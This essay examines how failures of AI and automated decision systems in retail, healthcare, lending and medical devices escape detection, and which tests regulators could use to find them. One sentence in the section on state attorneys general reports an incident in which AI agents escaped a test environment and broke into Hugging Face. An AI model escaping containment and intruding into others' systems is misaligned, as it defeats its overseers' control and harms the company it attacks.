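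Employees added photos of suspects to a watchlist that grew to tens of thousands of people. Cameras photographed customers, and software compared their faces with those on the watchlist and calculated a confidence score for each possible match. If the score passed a threshold, an employee's phone showed both photos and an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

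Rite Aid's system included a human check, since employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct. But the alerts generally left out the confidence score, and nobody trained employees to compare faces. Rite Aid told them to call out the suspect's name before asking the person to leave, but most watchlist entries had no name. In one case, employees called the police about a Black woman, although they described the watchlist photo as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

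Rite Aid had evidence of the errors. In May 2020 a store in the Bronx uploaded a photo that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, or about 30, and marked all of those "Bad Match". Rite Aid left the photo on the watchlist. Its policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but from December 2019 to July 2020 they didn't do so for about two thirds of them.

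Rite Aid's own records showed that staff weren't following the policy, so the failure was visible inside the company. It was much harder to see from outside, because Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal the system to customers or the media, and complaints about false accusations went to the company.

Reuters reporter Jeffrey Dastin learned of Rite Aid's facial recognition system from sources (Roush, 2020, *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition*). Reuters then visited 75 stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the equipment in 33 of them, Gizmodo Australia reported. The investigation led Rite Aid to abandon the system in July 2020, according to *Rite Aid 'left its customers facing humiliation,' says FTC* (Meyer, 2023).

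The FTC announced its settlement almost three and a half years later, when Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, and the company admitted nothing. The FTC banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid uses a similar system in future, it must tell people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them because of a match. That requirement addresses the detection problem, because a person who knows why an employee stopped her can point out the mistake.

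### Pieces and the error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2024). Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that the software presents as fact. The state concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

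A rate that low is hard to establish. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000 summaries, they would have to check 300,000 without finding a severe error. At four minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people. Pieces had enough summaries for this, since Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts its output at more than 5.4 million. The reviewers would still have to decide which errors were severe.

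A doctor couldn't check the claim from experience either. If she read 5,000 summaries a year, she would see a severe error about once every 20 years at the advertised rate, and about once every two years if the true rate were ten times as high. She might also miss the error, since she may be reading the summary because she has no time to read the full record.

The agreement requires Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

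Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its figure. It also said that the agreement dealt only with the hallucination rate and that the state's press release misrepresented it. The state's announcement doesn't give a different error rate, so the public can't tell who was right. The case is evidence that a state can demand proof of an accuracy claim, but it is weak evidence that the software harmed anyone.

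A similar federal case from April 2025 had a clearer factual basis. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing.

### Do authorities avoid the sector's own rules?

These cases could suggest that authorities prefer general consumer protection law to industry-specific controls. Pieces, Credit Acceptance and Rite Aid all fit that pattern, but Rite Aid is weaker evidence of a preference because the FTC had no federal control designed for face recognition in shops. Pieces may be weaker evidence too, since software that summarises records may fall outside the FDA's device rules.

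In its case against Earnest, Massachusetts used its consumer protection law, but its claims about default rates, refusal letters and immigration status also relied on federal credit law. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, presents the case as an example of how a state can regulate AI underwriting with existing statutes. Metrey also thinks the state objected to Earnest's failure to test the default rate for disparate impact, not to its use of the rate. But the state alleged that Earnest broke federal credit law each time it used the rate, so testing alone would not have satisfied the state.

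Relying on federal law also makes the state's case vulnerable to federal changes. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) took Earnest as a sign that states were still pursuing disparate impact claims. A year later, Regulation B stopped recognising them. Massachusetts would now have to base the same claim on its own law or persuade a court that the federal statute still covers disparate impact despite the regulation.

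The other three public actions don't fit this pattern. The SEC used duties specific to investment advisers against Two Sigma, CFPB examiners applied federal credit law directly, and the Justice Department used antitrust law against RealPage. Even a law written for a particular technology can go unused for years. When Texas sued Meta in 2022 over face recognition in photos, it used both its consumer law and a 2009 biometric data statute that nobody had sued under before, according to ACC's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025).

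General consumer law is attractive because its ban on deception applies to any software. If the state can prove that a company made a false claim, it doesn't have to prove that a reviewer skipped a file. But this approach relies on investigation after the fact, and a company that promises little about its software is harder to accuse of deception.

### Few failures, or few discoveries?

A control that fails silently usually produces no complaint, so the number of cases is a poor guide to the number of failures. The relationship is

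public cases = *N* × *d* × *a*

where *N* is the number of failed controls, *d* is the share that somebody detects, and *a* is the share of detected failures that leads to a public action. With 50 failures, 40% detected and half of those pursued, there would be ten cases. With 5,000 failures and only 0.4% detected, there would also be ten.

The cases that become public are mostly crude failures that victims could recognize or that left clear records. Rite Aid's customers knew that they weren't the people on the watchlist, Cigna's spreadsheets recorded how many refusals each doctor signed, and Earnest's internal chats recorded staff worries. But if an insurer's doctors opened every file for four minutes and always agreed with the software, the average review time wouldn't look suspicious and perhaps nobody would complain, even if the doctors had stopped thinking about the cases. Enforcement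 therefore can't show whether subtler failures like this are rare.

Complaints can also point to failures that didn't happen. The Apple Card complaints caused a national scandal, but New York's regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

The best way to find out whether failures are rare or just poorly detected would be to recheck a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone had complained. If an authority rechecked 300 refusals from one lender and found no mistakes, the lender's error rate on refusals would probably be below 1%. This works only if the reviewers have better information than the lender's model had.

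Comparing two independent ways of finding failures would also help estimate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose complaints identify 30 lenders that send inaccurate refusal letters, and examiners who choose lenders at random find 40, including 12 (40%) of the 30 identified by complaints. If the examiners found the same share of all such lenders, the total is about 100, and 42 remain undiscovered. If only three lenders were on both lists, the estimated total would be 400, with 333 undiscovered. The method underestimates the total if the same conspicuous lenders attract both complaints and examiners' attention.

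Authorities could also publish how many learned systems they examined and how many had faults, but bank examination reports are confidential. In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed changes to their disclosure rules that would let people share some of this information without prior approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). Easier sharing wouldn't by itself give the public those totals.

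### What bank examiners may still criticise

Bank examiners can find problems that no customer would notice, but new rules limit what they can do about them. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a joint rule on "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms examiners use to tell a bank to correct a problem. The rule took effect on 2 November.

The rule also sets two conditions for an unsafe or unsound practice, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must either have already done damage or be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. According to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026), the standard for a matter requiring attention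 is much the same, except that examiners may also issue one for a violation of banking law.

Suppose an examiner finds that a bank with $50 billion in assets never tested its credit model on recent immigrants, and that the model wrongly refused 400 of them. The bank lost perhaps $360,000 in profit, far too little to threaten its finances. Unless the examiner can show a violation of law, she probably can't issue a matter requiring attention. Inaccurate refusal letters are easier to criticise because they break Regulation B. But the OCC has also proposed dividing violations into "substantive" and "technical", and handling the technical ones less formally. It intends to focus on violations that matter most to a bank "or its customers", so inaccurate letters might still count as substantive.

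Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said the change is meant to have examiners put material financial risks and substantive violations ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks" (OCC (2026)). Winthrop & Weinstine's *Regulators Raise the Bar* adds that banks had complained for years about inconsistent findings and expectations with no clear link to financial risk or the law.

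The agencies are partly right, because an examiner who checks only documents will miss a silent failure. But the rule focuses examiners on harm to the bank, while wrongful refusals mostly harm applicants. Sanneh (September 2026) reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the higher bar leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing such risks.

The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Law360 reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap these limits, among other policies.

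Examiners will also visit some small banks less often. A new housing law requires the change, and regulators estimate that up to 188 community banks may qualify for an examination every 18 months (Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). A bank that retrained its model every month could go through 18 versions between visits.

### From federal agencies to the states

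Federal agencies have also retreated from fair lending enforcement. The CFPB removed the effects test because of its reading of the statute. The OCC stopped examining for disparate impact after an April 2025 executive order, which argued that the doctrine pushes businesses to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The January 2025 examinations had found disparities in models, and possible alternatives to those models, that no applicant could have discovered.

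States have taken over some of the enforcement. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest case as the latest example of state action after the federal government scaled back its own. States also settled with Credit Acceptance after the CFPB had withdrawn from its own case against the company.

But the states can't fully replace federal examiners. State examiners supervise state-chartered banks, but federal law largely reserves routine examinations of national banks to the OCC. A state attorney general can sue a national bank under some state laws, but first needs a reason to suspect the bank. State settlements also apply only within the state. Massachusetts can request Earnest's raw data on Massachusetts consumers, but a borrower in Ohio gets no payment from the $2.5 million and benefits from the new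 safeguards only if Earnest applies them there too.

The attorneys general want to protect this larger role. In November 2025, attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block state AI laws, warning of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025). In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They mainly cited a series of incidents in which AI agents acted unlawfully, including one in July when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

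The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes a letter from attorneys general that is mostly about companies that develop advanced AI, not the lenders and hospitals that use it. But two of the letter's demands could affect detection and enforcement more widely. The attorneys general want the government to lead responses to AI incidents and make the findings public, and they want state officials to have full authority to enforce any federal protections. Public findings would provide some of the missing data, but only about incidents that somebody had noticed.

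## What can regulators check instead of relying on a person's judgment?

A regulator that waits for reports will miss the failures that nobody has noticed. To find them, it needs evidence that banks, insurers and hospitals don't produce in their ordinary work. The table matches some possible checks with the assumptions behind the old rules.

| What the old rule relied on | What an authority could require | Main weakness |
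|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions show up in the results | Loans to a random sample of refused applicants | Some of these borrowers will default |
| The reviewer judges each case independently | Planted cases with known answers | Reviewers may learn to recognise them |
| The tool stays as approved | Clearances that expire without new performance data | Renewals can overwhelm the people who check them |
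| Users notice errors and report them | Rechecks of randomly chosen outputs | Rare errors need large samples |
| A person can state the reasons | Changing the inputs behind each stated reason and scoring again | The lender may still not know what the applicant could do |
| An expert can understand the method | Performance tests, simpler comparison models and limits on use | These only cover harms that somebody measures |

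### Lending to people the model refused

The car lender that refused 4,000 of its 5,000 applicants could find out how those 4,000 would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. If an officer picked the sample, the results would partly reflect his judgment.

Suppose 10% of the refused applicants would default. With *n* test loans, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / *n*)

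With 40 loans, or 1% of the refusals, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the lender would learn only that the rate is probably between 1% and 19%. To reduce the margin to 3 points, the lender would need about 384 loans, almost one for every ten people it refused.

In the earlier example, each bad loan cost the lender $8,000 and each good one earned it $900. At a 10% default rate, 384 test loans would roughly break even, because 38 defaults would cost about as much as the other 346 loans earned. At 20%, which is more realistic for people the model considers risky, the lender would lose about $338,000, or three quarters of what it earns on its 1,000 ordinary loans. A lender a hundred times larger would need no more test loans for the same precision, so the cost would hardly matter. Small lenders could pool their results if they used similar models.

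An overall default rate also wouldn't reveal much about the 400 good borrowers with short credit files. A random sample of 384 would include about 38 of them. The model would predict five defaults among them and the lender would see one or two, which could be luck. With 200 test loans to this group alone, the model would predict 28 defaults and the lender would see about eight, which would be very hard to explain as luck. So someone has to suspect which group the model misjudges before the test can confirm it.

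The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried something similar with a South African lender. The lender reconsidered a randomly chosen group of applicants it had narrowly refused, and the researchers compared them with the other applicants it had narrowly refused. They reported in 2010 that the loans left borrowers better off on average, even at an annual interest rate of about 200%. They also found some evidence that the loans were profitable. However, the experiment covered only people close to the lender's threshold.

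FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes "second look" models, which some American banks run only on applicants whom their main model has refused. The bank then sees how the applicants approved by the second model repay. It still learns nothing about how applicants refused by both models would have repaid, and both models may give low scores to people with short credit files.

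It is harder to say whether test loans are fair to borrowers. If the lender expects one in five to default, it expects about 77 of the 384 borrowers to damage their credit records and perhaps lose their cars, partly so that it can improve its model. The states objected to Credit Acceptance making loans it had reason to expect would fail. A test lender at least loses money on those failures, but its loss doesn't reduce the harm to the borrower. Refusing loans can also harm people who could have repaid, because they may pay more elsewhere or go without a car.

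The lender could make the test more acceptable by leaving out anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%, checking separately that each borrower can afford the payments, and telling borrowers that they are part of a test. It could also agree not to sue for any debt left after repossession, though this might make some borrowers less careful about repaying, which would distort the results a little. The lender would also learn nothing about the applicants it left out, but that seems reasonable if it avoids lending to people at high risk of default.

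### Planting cases in the reviewer's queue

A regulator could test whether an insurer's doctors really review the software's refusals by adding invented files to their queue. In each file, the software would propose refusing a treatment that the medical record clearly showed the patient needed. If the doctors overruled the software in 60 of 100 such files, the regulator could estimate that they catch about 60% of clear errors, give or take 10 percentage points. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each file would catch almost none. The regulator would also have to add some files with correct refusals, because otherwise a doctor who overruled every refusal would get a perfect score.

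Airports have tested their screeners this way for decades. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether she caught the false weapon. Undercover teams also test whole checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Records showing that staff had screened every passenger would not have revealed these failures. The result became public only through a leak, because governments have security reasons to keep such figures secret. Those reasons don't apply to health insurers, so a regulator could publish the share of test cases each company catches.

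The tests have to look like ordinary work, because people miss more when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. Radiologists missed 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. An announced test with many errors in it would make an insurer's doctors look much better than they are.

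Planting errors in files may also make reviewers more attentive. When software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer has little reason to keep looking. She has more reason to read carefully if one file in 50 contains a planted error and she learns afterwards which ones she missed. It is uncertain whether this would keep a doctor attentive through hundreds of written files, because reading them is quite different from looking for a knife in a bag.

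If a doctor takes three hours to write each planted case, 100 cases would take 300 hours, and the regulator would need new ones regularly. An insurer that wrote its own would be tempted to make them easy. Reviewers might also recognise the invented patients, perhaps because their records are unusually tidy. A planted case needs an answer that experts agree on, so a good catch rate shows that reviewers are paying attention, but not that they decide difficult cases well.

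### Giving clearances an end date

Lee and colleagues, who studied device recalls, suggested letting clearances lapse if no confirming data arrive. The FDA could clear the heart software for three years, for example, and renew the clearance only if the maker showed how the software had performed on recent patients. A predetermined change control plan makes the maker test its own changes to the software, but an expiry date would also require a test when only the hospitals' scanners had changed. Congress would probably have to give the FDA this power for ordinary 510(k) devices.

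The renewal test would have to be large enough to detect a rise in errors. The earlier test of 600 scans included only 18 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The maker would need about 85 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of seriously wrong figures in this group had doubled from 10% to 20%. That would take roughly 2,800 random scans, or far fewer if the maker looked for these patients specifically. The maker should not choose the hospitals, because it will know which ones get good results.

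Requiring regular renewal can create backlogs, as it did in Europe. EU certificates for medical devices last at most five years, and a private body approved by a national authority must reassess a device before renewing its certificate. When the EU introduced stricter rules, these bodies couldn't recertify older products fast enough. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to as late as the end of 2028, partly to avoid shortages. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the fixed five-year limit with periodic reviews.

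An end date also creates pressure to renew. If 300 hospitals depend on a program, a regulator will hesitate to switch it off because a report is late. The regulator could stop new sales first and give hospitals a year to replace the software. Without an automatic consequence, though, makers may fall behind on their reports. US drug companies can get accelerated approval for some drugs if they promise to confirm the benefit in later trials. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and about a third of those were past their planned completion dates.

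### Finding errors that nobody reported

In the earlier example, the heart software missed 200 weak hearts in a year and the FDA received one report. Suppose the software had called 50,000 scans normal that year. If cardiologists remeasured a random 1,000 of these, they would find about four of the misses. An analyst would estimate from those four that there were 200 errors in all, with a plausible range of about 50 to 500. This estimate is imprecise but far better than a single report, and the remeasuring would take the cardiologists about 83 hours at five minutes a scan.

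Later outcomes can provide the same kind of evidence. Britain's breast screening programme uses cancer records to identify women who were diagnosed after a normal screening result and before their next appointment. Specialists can then re-examine the old mammograms and judge whether the cancer was already visible. This process doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it takes years and works best when a national health service can link its records. A private US hospital may never learn that a former patient was diagnosed elsewhere.

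Both methods need records of what the software did. These should include the inputs, the model version, the output and what the person did next, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later. For insurers, they should also show which documents the doctor opened. State insurance regulators have been testing an examination tool that covers performance monitoring, change histories and whether the company can audit an AI-generated outcome, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The regulators planned to consider a final version at their fall meeting.

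Companies may not use the records they keep. Rite Aid, for example, had figures showing that its employees weren't recording the results of face recognition alerts. A regulator would do better to require a monthly error estimate from a random sample, and to decide in advance the error rate at which the company must stop using the software.

### Checking a model that nobody can fully explain

FinRegLab's April 2026 framework, drawn up with four large lenders (Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony), includes a way to test the reasons given in refusal letters. Suppose a letter cites too many late card payments. The lender replaces all the inputs behind that reason with those of one of its best applicants, chosen at random. It then rescores the application and checks whether the score has improved and the reason has dropped down the list of reasons. It repeats this with several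 good applicants and averages the results. Then it does the same for reasons the letter left out, to see whether any would have made a bigger difference.

This test can distinguish the two 40-point models that gave an applicant identical Shapley values. High card balances would pass as a reason only under the model where paying them down recovers her points. The lender would then know that its explanation tool is misleading, but would still have to work out what to write to her.

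A computer can also run the test quickly. Checking four reasons for each of 1,000 refusals, with 20 substitutions per reason, means scoring 80,000 applications. FinRegLab acknowledges that the results aren't perfect proof, because related inputs may fall under different reasons. Some banks have automated their checks on explanation tools in response to past agency guidance. This makes the withdrawal of the 2022 circular more worrying, because other lenders now have less reason to do the same.

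To check the model as a whole, some of the banks make their developers build a simpler model for comparison. They generally accept a complex model only if it predicts better, but differ on how much better it must be. They also adapt their monitoring to models with hundreds of inputs, for example by paying more attention to changes in the most influential inputs. A small bank that buys its model may be unable to do much of this, because some suppliers reveal very little. FinRegLab suggests that banks ask before signing the contract what the supplier will share, including how it tested the reasons given for refusing credit. The framework has little on fair lending because the rules were changing when FinRegLab wrote it. The participating banks did not necessarily endorse every technique in it.

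FinRegLab's framework mainly covers what a lender's own staff can do. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors wrote its September 2026 guide for examiners. The guide covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed lenders that aren't banks, according to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. This matters for a company such as Earnest, which is outside the federal model risk guidance altogether. The guide also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, states were making AI part of routine examinations and setting expectations for how firms document it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

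The guide's questions, document lists and risk tiers will help examiners find out which systems a lender uses and who is responsible for them. But examiners can find silent failures only by testing. For example, an examiner could pick 100 refusal letters and have the lender run FinRegLab's test on them while she watches, and she would learn more from that than from a policy on explainability.

In September 2025, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suggested that supervisors might accept a model that is hard to explain but performs better, provided the bank has adequate safeguards. Their paper, *Managing explanations* by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, noted that existing guidance on model risk is hard to apply to complex AI models and that explanation tools such as SHAP can be inaccurate or unstable. For models that determine how much capital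 a bank must hold, the safeguards could include restricting the model to certain kinds of loans or setting a floor under its results. If a standard formula set the requirement at $100 million and the floor was 72.5%, the bank would have to hold at least $72.5 million, whatever its own model produced.

That trade-off makes sense for a bank's capital, because a floor limits the damage even if nobody knows why the model was wrong. It is harder to apply to a refused applicant. US law gives her a right to the reasons, and a more accurate model doesn't replace her chance to point out that a debt isn't hers. The nearest equivalent to a floor would be a rule requiring the lender to take a second look at any applicant whom a simple comparison model would approve.

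Engineers have found a way to make such a trade-off explicit. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of checking X-rays of welds for defects: a human inspector, a neural network, and a combination in which the network sends suspected serious defects to the inspector. They priced each kind of mistake and calculated which method had the lowest expected cost. The network classified 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. On their assumptions, an undetected crack costs almost £49,000 on average, so the network's misses cost about £1,500 per cracked weld, compared with £350 for a human inspection. But most welds are sound, and inspecting those by hand wastes money. If cracks were the only defect, the combination would have the lowest expected cost when more than 87.2% of welds had no defect.

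This comparison doesn't require anyone to understand the network, and it includes the cost of current practice. The example assumes a perfect inspector, which favours the human. It also shows a familiar weakness, because the inspector never sees a cracked weld that the network classifies as sound. For credit, the result would depend on whose losses are counted. A lender might count only its own and leave out the $1,200 that each wrongly refused borrower pays elsewhere, unless a regulator required it to include that amount.

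### The European duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include software that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness and AI in medical devices that already need an outside assessment. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for bias, design the system to record events automatically, ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, and monitor performance after the sale. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

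The Act would add substantially to existing law on credit scoring. Before using a scoring system, a lender would have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A refused applicant could ask the lender to explain clearly the system's role in the decision, if other EU law doesn't already give her that right. But the system's provider generally assesses its own compliance, so lenders might use a system that no outsider has tested. Medical devices already go through an outside assessment, which under the Act would also cover requirements on data, logs and human oversight. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

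The Act requires providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. But nobody has to measure whether those people catch mistakes, so a company could comply with an on-screen warning and a training course. The doctors in Pakistan had taken an AI training course, and planted errors still misled them.

An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for medical devices on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. That is a fair point, but the delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already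 on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A lender that introduces a model in November 2027 may therefore be able to use it for years without complying, and it isn't clear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant change.

### Could the new checks become paperwork too?

The main objection to all this is that companies already have plenty of controls. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a voluntary framework that more than 100 financial institutions helped to develop, and calls it "not another governance checklist". The framework has 230 control objectives and a guide of about 400 pages explaining what evidence would satisfy them. If each control took two hours a quarter to document, a bank would spend 1,840 hours a year on the documentation, about one employee's full-time work.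 That work would help the 400 refused borrowers only if at least one of the controls made somebody look at their cases.

Making a framework voluntary doesn't remove the paperwork burden. Banks typically comply closely with guidance such as the OCC's examiner framework, even though it isn't legally binding (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). The burden is greatest for small firms, which need many of the same documents as large ones but have fewer people to write them.

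The checks in the table could lose their value in the same way. A lender could make 384 test loans and never analyse them. An insurer could reuse planted files until every doctor recognised them, and a regulator could renew clearances without reading the data. Still, these checks are harder to fake than a signature, because each produces a number that can be bad. If doctors catch 12 of 100 planted errors, a well-written oversight policy won't raise that number.

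That advantage depends on who runs the test and what happens after a bad result. A company that designs its own test and keeps the result private has a strong incentive to make the test easy. An outside tester needs access to the system, which companies may resist by citing privacy or trade secrets, and the regulator needs staff who can evaluate the results. The FDA has lost many of its AI scientists. A regulator with so few staff might do better to run one or two of these tests properly at the largest firms and stop collecting some of the documents it now collects from every firm.
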